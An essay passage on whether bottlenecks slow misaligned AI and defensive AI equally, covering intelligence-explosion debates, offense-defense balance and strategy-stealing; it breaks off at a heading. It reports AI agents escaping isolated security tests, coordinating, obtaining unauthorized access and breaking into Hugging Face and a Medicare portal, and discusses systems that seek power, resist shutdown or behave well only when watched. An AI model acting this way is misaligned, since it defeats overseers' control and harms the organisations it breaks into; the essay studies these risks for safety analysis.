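# Do Research and Physical Bottlenecks Slow Misaligned AI and Defensive AI Equally?

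## The bottleneck objection and what an equal slowdown would mean

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better successor. Philosophers call the prediction that this will happen the singularity hypothesis, and the best-known argument that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity depends on it. Critics reply that scarce computing power ("compute"), slow experiments, ideas that get harder to find and physical limits will keep progress gradual. These are all bottlenecks, meaning inputs or steps that limit the whole process because nobody can speed them up as fast as the rest.

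Suppose the critics are right that once AI systems match skilled professionals at most work, they will improve slowly, over decades instead of months. Suppose also that some of these systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject. Engineers, inspectors and legislators work against them, with help from defensive AI, which people use to find, prevent or repair harm. A slower pace gives these defenders more time, but they also have to do research and build things. If the same bottlenecks slow both sides equally, the extra years may help the defenders little. If defensive work needs more of what is scarce, the slowdown may even weaken their position relative to misaligned AI.

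### Thorstad's case for slow growth

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the extreme growth that proponents expect afterwards. In one model by Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to shape the debate, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

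Thorstad argues that machines are unlikely, on the face of it, to exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice, so anyone who claims they will needs strong evidence, and showing that physics permits it isn't enough. He then compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy catches go first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because firms put vastly more labor and money into the research. In his view, replacing human researchers with AI would not remove this difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves.

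Thorstad argues that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. In general, if they can speed up only a share *p* of the work, the total speedup never exceeds a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). He also points to physical constraints: transistors are already only about ten atoms across, circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities engineers have been improving. Exponential increases in compute have brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

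The evidence from games is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. The fishing argument is better supported, but it applies most strongly to research far from the starting point. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

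Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that an intelligence explosion would let one system pull so far ahead that it could impose its will on everyone. Thorstad holds that without the explosion, anyone who still predicts an existential catastrophe faces three problems. First, it is harder to explain how a single system would come to dominate, because slower progress gives rivals time to compete and humanity time to learn and react. Second, they have to show that weaker systems, which might hack, earn money and manipulate people, could thereby end or permanently curtail humanity's prospects. Third, if the danger is distant, the case for acting today is weaker, because safety work on current technology may not fit whatever replaces it.

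Thorstad claims only that this shifts the burden of argument. But his brief remark about time to react, which he takes from Bostrom, assumes that people's reactions don't face the same bottlenecks as what they are reacting to.

### Power without an explosion

A second gap is that the singularity hypothesis is only one route by which AI might gain dangerous power. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, treats it separately from the Problem of Power-Seeking. In that problem, systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist shutdown, because some subgoals serve almost any final goal. A system built to prove theorems, for example, could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers, and it can't prove anything once it is switched off. If such systems succeed on a large scale, they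 come into conflict with people over resources. Developers might deploy them anyway, because of pressure from competitors or because a system behaves safely during development and dangerously afterwards.

The systems could obtain power by becoming superintelligent, which an intelligence explosion would help them do. Bales and colleagues give two other routes. Because software is easy to copy, a large population of capable systems could gain collective power through cooperation. People might also hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. Bales and colleagues do not say that these routes work without an intelligence explosion, but this is easy to infer, since neither copying a program nor trusting it requires the program to become much smarter than its makers.

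*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the AI company OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. The paper divides the roughly 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on a research task that would take a person a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. If that holds, an AI that reached expert level and then never improved again could still run as millions of copies.

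Large numbers alone would not give AI copies power. They would also have to cooperate toward something people reject, and people can delay, limit or perhaps reverse a handover of power. There is now some small-scale evidence of cooperation. Chan and colleagues describe how, in 2026, OpenAI ran security tests with roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorization and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. This is far from disempowering humanity, and it does not meet Thorstad's demand for a worked-out path from hacking to catastrophe. Bales and colleagues call the main questions unsettled. Refuting the intelligence explosion would rule out one route to catastrophe, but whether other routes could lead there remains open.

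### Where the dispute over an explosion stands

Thorstad was arguing largely from the history of other industries. In 2026 economists began to put numbers from AI companies into the same kind of model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress has become a self-sustaining acceleration, by which they mean that AI systems suffice to accelerate progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute. Better algorithms raise AI capability, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Whether that loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on the product of three responses:

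return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

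The observed productivity gain per point is below the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025. In a survey, the company's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point over those 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining, but they expect the gain per point to be rising, and their model does not rule out an acceleration soon.

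Chan and colleagues look further ahead, to a time when AI does all AI research. They use estimates of the return to research effort, *r*, in three subfields of AI. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. In two of the three subfields, however, the range of uncertainty extends well below 1. Nobody yet knows, also, whether the compute needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. If it does, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce explosive progress.

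Newer evidence has shifted the argument without settling it. Naam (2026) made the sceptical case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. According to a later post on the same blog, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of Anthropic based on access to the company. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes the study's main finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. But Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most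 useful. Other sceptics note that the company's spending on compute has been growing faster than its models' capabilities.

The claim that AI does not speed up AI research at all now looks hard to defend. Whether bottlenecks will stop the speed-up from feeding on itself remains open. A doubled pace at one company, on well-specified tasks and with growing inputs, falls short of what Cunningham and colleagues mean by self-sustaining. We can still ask what a world with binding bottlenecks would be like, as long as we treat the bottlenecks as an assumption. Progress in that world may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities whose results a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics, than across all of AI's abilities.

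### Which bottleneck, and which balance

Progress can be slow because of research, physical or institutional bottlenecks. A research bottleneck limits how fast anyone can produce new knowledge. For example, developers may have to wait three months or more for a leading AI model to finish training. A physical bottleneck limits how fast people can make and deliver things. After scientists design a vaccine, it still has to be manufactured, shipped and injected into one person after another. An institutional bottleneck is the time people and organizations need to decide and act. Chan and colleagues note that legal safeguards can take years to establish. One of these bottlenecks can be severe while another is mild, so we can't tell who is slowed just from knowing that progress is slow.

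To compare the two sides one also needs a measure of who has the easier task. The offense-defense balance is the cost of a given attack relative to the cost of preventing it:

balance = attacker's cost of reaching the goal ÷ defender's cost of preventing it

A high value favors the defender. If breaking into a company's network costs $1 million and keeping the intruder out costs $100,000, the balance is 10. The balance depends on the attacker, the defender and the attacker's goal. It changes if the intruder would accept any one of a thousand companies, since he can pick the weakest. It also changes if the target is a small clinic with no security staff, or if the intruder wants to control the network for years instead of copying one file. So there is no single balance between "AI" and "humanity". The balance for a misaligned system that needs only money and a place to run differs from the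 balance for one that must defeat every government.

The balance also shifts as technology improves. Suppose the cost of some attack halves every year and the cost of preventing it halves every two years. The ratio of attack cost to prevention cost then halves every two years, which favors the attacker. If both sides slow threefold, the ratio halves every six years instead. A slowdown is symmetric in the strict sense when it divides the speed of attack and the speed of defense by the same factor, as this one does. By itself, it doesn't reverse the trend, because the two sides pass through the same positions in the same order, only later.

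### Three claims inside "symmetric"

When someone says that bottlenecks affect both sides equally, the statement may mean any of three things:

1. AI-driven attack and AI-driven defense slow by the same factor.
2. All attack and all defense slow by the same factor, including the parts that people, laws and factories carry out.
3. The chance of catastrophe stays the same.

People slide easily from the top of this list to the bottom, and each step needs an argument of its own.

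Slowing all AI-driven work equally does not slow all work equally if part of the defense moves at a speed that does not depend on AI. Some defenses are AI-paced, meaning that their speed depends on AI capability. The standard example is automated searching for flaws in software. Others, such as law, inspection and public debate, are human-paced and depend on people and institutions. If AI-driven research would produce a new method of attack in two years and the legal safeguard against it takes four, the attack comes first. If bottlenecks then slow AI-driven work threefold without slowing the legislature, the attack takes six years and the safeguard is ready two years before it. The defenders gain in this example even though AI-driven attack and AI-driven defense slow equally.

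Chan and colleagues argue that when AI progress is fast, threats and countermeasures in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity could both move at the speed of AI. In other fields, countermeasures depend more on physical activities, so an explosion in AI progress would leave them behind. This is a reason to welcome slower progress, but there are two complications. Even in cybersecurity, they add, an organization's internal procedures can delay its defenders. And defenses that move at human speed often cannot begin until people see the threat. If legislators start work only after AI has demonstrated the danger, slower AI also delays their start, which removes part of the gain in the example.

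Their comparison of viruses and vaccines shows the opposite possibility. A virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas every dose of vaccine has to be manufactured, delivered and administered. A shortage of factories therefore slows only the vaccine, and a worse shortage helps the attacker more.

Even if all attack and all defense do improve at equally reduced rates, the chance of catastrophe could still change. Some models of conflict predict a stage at which attackers are ahead, under the name of offensive-then-defensive scaling. If that stage lasts one year and the chance of a disastrous attack is 5% a year, the risk is 5%. If it lasts three years, the risk rises to about 14%, unless attempts become rarer in the same proportion. The extra time might also lower the risk by allowing a treaty or a change in public opinion that would not have happened in a shorter period. The chance of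 catastrophe stays the same only if everything that affects it slows in proportion, or if the effects of whatever doesn't slow happen to cancel out.

The timing of the slowdown also matters. A delay before dangerous systems exist postpones the danger and gives defenses that develop at human pace more time, though Thorstad's worry that early safety work will not fit later technology applies fully here. If the delay comes after such systems exist, defenders can study them directly, but the systems have the same years to earn money, multiply and win trust, and each year carries some chance of disaster.

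Thorstad's reasons for expecting slow growth apply mainly to the later stages of AI progress. He grants that machines may come near human intelligence, and the obstacles he describes grow as progress moves far beyond present knowledge. If only vastly superhuman systems could threaten humanity, those obstacles would delay the threat. But if large numbers of human-level systems would be enough, as the power-seeking argument allows, most of the slowdown he predicts would come after dangerous systems already existed.

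## The case that slower progress gives defenders time

Defenses such as law and inspection move at a human pace, and a better AI model does little to speed them up. If AI improves more slowly, people get more of this work done before each advance in AI capability, without working harder.

As chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei helps to cause the mismatch between the pace of AI and the pace of government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He worries that the first actions governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology.

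### The arithmetic

One common yardstick for AI progress is task length: the longest tasks that a system completes about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose task length doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, and a defense such as a new inspection law takes 24 months from first draft to first inspection. During those months task length doubles six times, so it grows 64-fold. If doubling takes eight months instead, it doubles three times and grows 8-fold. In general, for a defense that takes *T* months and a doubling time of *d* months:

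growth in task length during the delay = 2^(*T*/*d*)

If drafting began when AI could do two days' work, then by the time inspectors arrived in the faster world, AI systems could do about six months' work (128 working days). In the slower world, the systems could do about three weeks' work, which is much closer to what the legislators had in mind.

| Time the defense takes | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 8 months |
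|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| 48 months | 4,096-fold | 64-fold |

The table shows that slower progress matters most for the slowest defenses, and that halving the pace of AI helps the inspectors as much as halving the time the law takes. The 4,096 should not be taken as a forecast.

Few defenses are purely human-paced. Suppose that 18 of the 24 months go to drafting, consultation and hiring, and the other 6 to technical research that AI largely carries out. Bottlenecks that halve the pace of all AI-driven work stretch the research to 12 months and the whole project to 30. With doublings every eight months, that makes 3.75 doublings, or about 13-fold growth. This is worse than 8-fold but far better than 64-fold. If *H* months are human-paced, *A* months are AI-paced, and bottlenecks slow AI-driven work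 by a factor of *s*, then:

doublings during the delay = *H*/(*s* × *d*) + *A*/*d*

Here *d* is the original doubling time. The slowdown shrinks only the human-paced term, so the AI-paced research still takes 1.5 doublings however severe the bottlenecks become.

Slower progress helps even legislators who wait until AI has frightened them. They start at the same level of AI capability whether progress is fast or slow, but when it is slower, capability doubles fewer times before they finish.

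A 64-fold increase in task length does not make systems 64 times as dangerous. If there is some task length at which systems become dangerous without the new law, the law needs to take effect before they reach it. In the original example, the slowdown changes the outcome only if that threshold is between 8 and 64 times the starting task length. At 4 times, the law comes too late with or without the slowdown, and at 100 times, it comes in time either way.

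### Failures that people can see

Gradual progress might also let people learn from mistakes while the mistakes are still survivable. In 2023, two writers outside OpenAI made the best case they could for the company's strategy in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and "takeoff" is the period when AI becomes extremely powerful. Neither writer fully accepted the case, but its central claim, that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, still holds up. During takeoff, safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them. Governments, which seldom anticipate problems, have actual ones to respond to. Ordinary people get practice living with AI and countering its bad effects.

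Slower progress helps defenders only if it comes in small steps. A sudden jump could carry AI past existing safeguards. When each generation of AI is similar enough to the one before, people can learn about the newer systems by studying the older ones, and perhaps use the older ones to help make the newer ones safe.

The events of summer 2026 came close to this pattern. Hugging Face detected, contained and publicly disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* (2026). OpenAI then traced the break-in to its own test, for which it had reduced the models' usual refusals, and released preliminary findings to help other defenders understand what such models could do. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems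 during security tests, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026).

OpenAI was by then tightening its controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, less network and tool access, better encryption of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and more monitoring. OpenAI also stopped any work on its upcoming model, Astra, that did not meet the new requirements. The break-in and the new rules were only weeks apart, but the break-in was not the only cause. OpenAI also could not rule out that Astra was able to carry out sophisticated attacks on its own.

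People disagreed, however, about what the failure showed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue". In her view, the models had pursued a task they were given, under a faulty reward, and few people understood how weak the containment around such tests is. People who accept her reading will build better containment, while those who think the models' goals were the problem will want to change how companies train them. People with either view can want slower progress, because it gives them longer to settle such questions.

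Slower progress gives defenders more time to act on each failure before a stronger system arrives, but it does not by itself produce more failures to learn from. If each generation of models fails in public five times, it does so whether the next generation is six months or two years away. Some failures may also never become visible. A system that behaves well whenever anyone is watching misleads its developers, and OpenAI has found that its models get harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers may therefore learn most in the limited period after systems become capable enough to be instructive and before they can hide what they do.

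### Slowness that people choose and slowness that nobody chose

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues for "capability restraint", or deliberately holding back AI development, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He notes that making AI safe takes time, and that people fail if they don't have enough of it before each new stage. He hopes AI will take over much of alignment research, because human researchers are too few and too slow, but he argues that the AI researchers' results would still depend on how much time they have.

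Carlsmith also points out that if safe superintelligence would cure diseases and reduce other dangers, each year of delay means deaths it might have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at around 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both these deaths and this risk, another year of delay would be worth it as long as it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks each added year could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades, since researchers would make the easiest gains first. He reports that Bostrom, considering only the interests of people alive today, arrives at a delay of a few years at most.

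Nobody chooses how long a bottleneck lasts by weighing added safety against lives lost. If scarce chips or hard-to-find ideas delay superintelligence by forty years, the last decade of delay causes as many deaths as the first but may add much less safety. So someone can believe that slower progress helps defenders without believing that a longer delay is always better.

Bottlenecks also have an advantage over restraint by the leading developers, which doesn't stop algorithms from improving elsewhere. This is the problem that troubles Carlsmith most. On one estimate he cites, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader stood still, a group with a tenth of its compute could then catch up in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. Governments would find secret algorithmic research very hard to detect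 without frightening amounts of surveillance. Carlsmith concludes that an international agreement might hold for a few years but probably not for decades.

A research bottleneck would slow the secret group too. If better algorithms became so hard to find that the halving time doubled to sixteen months, the group with a tenth of the compute would need about four and a half years, and the group with a hundredth almost nine. This delay would require neither a treaty nor giving one country or agency the power to police everyone else, which Carlsmith counts among the main dangers of restraint. But if chips were scarce while algorithms kept improving at the old rate, small groups would keep gaining.

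A second advantage of restraint over bottlenecks is that governments can choose what to restrain. A government that pauses large training runs can exempt safety research, and Carlsmith thinks it should. No one can grant that exemption from a bottleneck, but bottlenecks may still slow alignment research more or less than other AI research. Much of the case that slower progress gives defenders time depends on whether they do.

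The 2023 post on slow takeoff also warns about "overhang", unused capacity that lets AI advance suddenly once something releases it. If a government bans large training runs while factories go on making chips, the first runs after the ban may be enormous. A shortage of chips doesn't create an overhang, but a shortage of ideas might, because chips would pile up until someone had the missing idea. Progress could then become very fast after years of being slow, leaving people few years they could learn from.

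### A year or two, many years, or decades

People who want more time disagree about how much would help. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect there to be plenty of time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products on them, and the slower process of people and organizations learning to use those products. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy similarly over decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

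They are therefore calm about misaligned AI. They argue that an organization will try a system on smaller jobs before trusting it with anything important, and that a system that badly misreads its instructions will fail at those jobs first. They want governments to use the available decades to build resilience, for instance by strengthening the defenses of likely targets, and they oppose trying to restrict powerful AI to a few actors.

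This is a good reply to the fear that people will hand over power overnight, but it works less well against systems that take what nobody has given them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test; they had not gradually earned trust there through smaller jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the harm was modest and that they already recommend stronger defenses at the targets. But in that case the time available to defenders depends on how fast AI learns to break in, rather than on how slowly offices and factories adopt it.

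In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend it on alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are an almost endless source of insight. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), he would use the time to run AI companies more carefully, improve alignment, study what happens inside models and test them for longer.

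Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If that is the critical level of capability, progress would have to slow by a factor of two to three to give defenders an extra year, stretching 6 months to 18 or 12 months to 24. Two extra years would require a factor of three to five.

Anthropic's first step is much smaller. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically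 in his view, that there will be six more generations of models between the start of AI self-improvement and the dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total between a year and a year and a half, about what Amodei asked for in September. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

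In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland says he thinks a year or two of slowdown would be too short, even if everyone used it well. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, do not think researchers are that close to knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want the two countries to agree to slow down. Amodei and Lifland agree that time helps but disagree about how much risk each year of research removes, and there is no accepted way to measure that.

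### Do people use the time?

All these estimates assume that defenders use the extra time. The best evidence on whether AI companies would comes from their own pauses in 2026. In August, Alex Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the uses as securing its research environments, monitoring more of the reasoning that models write out as they work, and alignment research. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which it said put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. By December it was unclear whether that pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* (2026).

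Anthropic put off pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when the work is finished. The company also kept releasing products, including new models on November 9. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

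So the companies did use at least part of their time on defense, apparently more on containing models and securing systems than on the deeper problem of the models' goals. But a pause makes slower progress look better for defense than a bottleneck would. Anthropic could move people to security because it had chosen to put off other work. If a shortage of chips or ideas had slowed it instead, its managers might have told the same people to work harder on making models more capable.

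Some institutions can also move quickly. In September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR published its findings, with Anthropic's redactions. The process took only about two months, or half a doubling at the four-month rate, partly because Anthropic had asked for the inspection.

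Governments have been slower. The European Union's AI Act set duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In July 2026 an amendment delayed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. During the first delay, which is 16 months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 16-fold if it doubles every four months and 4-fold if it doubles every eight. In Illinois, where Anthropic supported a transparency bill in early 2026, audits of AI developers don't begin until 2028. Neither measure was designed mainly to stop misaligned AI from seizing power, so both are better evidence of how fast legislatures move than of how strong defenses are.

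The EU's delay confirms that human-paced defenses take years, often more than planned, which is a reason to want slower AI. But it also undermines the calendar-time argument, because the arithmetic treats the 24 months as fixed. If officials postpone a law whenever they think they have time, slower AI makes the law slower too. If AI progress slows by half and the law takes 48 months instead of 24, task length still grows 64-fold before the law takes effect. Defenders gain only to the extent that their own schedules stretch less than AI's.

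Time also passes before defenders learn of an incident. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after it happened. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 60% in 84 days. If it doubles every eight months, it grows by about 27%. With slower progress, the systems in use when the government found out would have been less far ahead of the one that got in, though no one would have noticed the access sooner.

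### Quiet years

The most damaging objection is that institutions act under pressure, and slow progress reduces that pressure. In its October 2026 proposals for protecting computer systems, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI gives defenders an advantage they may soon lose. It also lists insecure software, weak access controls, and too little money for maintenance and recovery as problems that need fixing. By OpenAI's own account these problems have persisted for decades, so defenders had time to deal with them.

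AI policy has followed the same pattern. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary technology, like the latest consumer app, and he could not persuade them to do much more than leave it alone. The talk of slowing down came after things had gone wrong. Siddiqui describes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised a joint pause with rival companies in September 2026, after employees had resigned, former researchers had issued warnings, and the company had disclosed that its agents had coordinated to escape their test environments. If people start work only after a scare, doubling the time before the first scare does not help them.

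The reply is that slower progress also gives people more time after the scare. If AI takes twice as long to get from its first alarming failure to real danger, people have twice as long to act while they are alarmed. Carlsmith expects political will to grow as evidence accumulates and AI affects more people, and he calls political will the first and most central bottleneck to serious restraint. For the same reason, the 2023 post favors giving up time before takeoff to gain time during it.

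Defenders can also make some use of the years before AI's dangers are clear. Amodei points to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A law written in 2023 to prevent AI disasters could easily have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore pushed for laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and California and New York passed such laws. These laws do little to stop a dangerous system, but they help people notice one.

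Still, alarm does not guarantee that governments will act. Within days of Amodei's September essay, the heads of several rival companies had backed him, but the governments that would have to enforce a slowdown had not. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China said the call came from a "Cold War playbook". Trump later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the White House produced an accord with the industry that recommended steps like the ones Amodei had proposed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed both and asked for binding law, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

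The reply also depends on people staying alarmed. In 2026 the break-ins came within weeks of one another, while AI was visibly improving every month. If the same incidents had been spread over a decade, governments might have had time to investigate and legislate after each one, before the next. But people might also have grown used to them, as they have to large thefts of personal data. We cannot tell from 2026 which would have happened, because the failures and the rapid progress came together.

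## The case that bottlenecks slow both sides alike

Slower AI helps laws and inspections because people carry them out at their own pace. But much of a contest with misaligned AI might be over money, computers and factories, and people would use their own AI to compete for them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) cautiously concludes that people could keep their share of the world in such a contest, which suggests that bottlenecks would make little difference to who wins.

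### One percent against ninety-nine

Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group adopts the AI's strategy. If the AI rents out computers or buys land, every group does the same. The AI then has no advantage over any single group, so each of the hundred competitors can expect an equal share of future influence, and people can expect 99% in total.

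This case depends on what Christiano calls the "strategy-stealing assumption": for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that wins a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible, like money or political power, because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run. In game theory, a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used, so people don't have to watch the AI and imitate it. It is enough if their own AI systems are as good at finding strategies as the misaligned one.

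Christiano builds on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, every player chooses an action, and the actions determine how the players divide a fixed total of 1. The game is symmetric if a player's share depends on what everyone does and never on who the player is. Taylor proves the following for any whole number *k* above 1:

a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, if it knows its opponents' policy

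In the proof, the coalition forms *k* − 1 teams, each as large as the opposing side, and every team independently follows the opponents' policy (a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random). By symmetry, each team expects as much as the opponents do, so the opponents can't expect more than 1/*k*. Setting *k* to 100 gives the 99 groups. The guarantee holds whatever the unknown facts about the world are, so people don't have to predict which resources will become valuable.

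The theorem is weaker outside the game than it sounds. Taylor notes that the best way for an agent to gain resources depends on its situation, such as its location. People would have to translate the AI's behavior into a general method for gaining resources from whatever situation one is in, and she doesn't know how they would do that. The total amount of resources is also fixed in her game, but in a real conflict one side can destroy what both are fighting over.

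### What scarcity would change

Neither Christiano nor Taylor discusses bottlenecks, so applying their argument to bottlenecks is an inference. Suppose the AI and the 99 groups all need the same chips, laboratories and factories, and each doubles its resources every year. After five years, each has 32 times as much as before, and the AI still has 1% of the total. If scarcity triples the doubling time, each has only about three times as much after five years, but the AI's share is still 1%.

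Equal slowing is reassuring only if people start well ahead. A misaligned AI that began with 60% of the resources would still keep its 60% if bottlenecks slowed both sides equally, and Taylor shows that a minority coalition can't in general guarantee itself more than a negligible share.

The example also assumes a particular kind of growth. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that exponential growth preserves ratios of power, but faster-than-exponential growth lets a leader pull further ahead. Suppose one AI has twice the resources of another. If both double their resources every year, the ratio stays at two to one. If the larger AI's size lets it double every six months while the smaller one still takes a year, the larger will have four times as much after a year.

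An intelligence explosion would be this faster kind of growth, so bottlenecks that prevented one would also keep a small lead from becoming a large one. That helps defenders if a misaligned AI is slightly ahead, but deprives them of a chance to get out of its reach if they are ahead. Slowing both sides equally preserves their shares only if the bottlenecks change the speed of growth but not its form.

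### When people can't copy the AI

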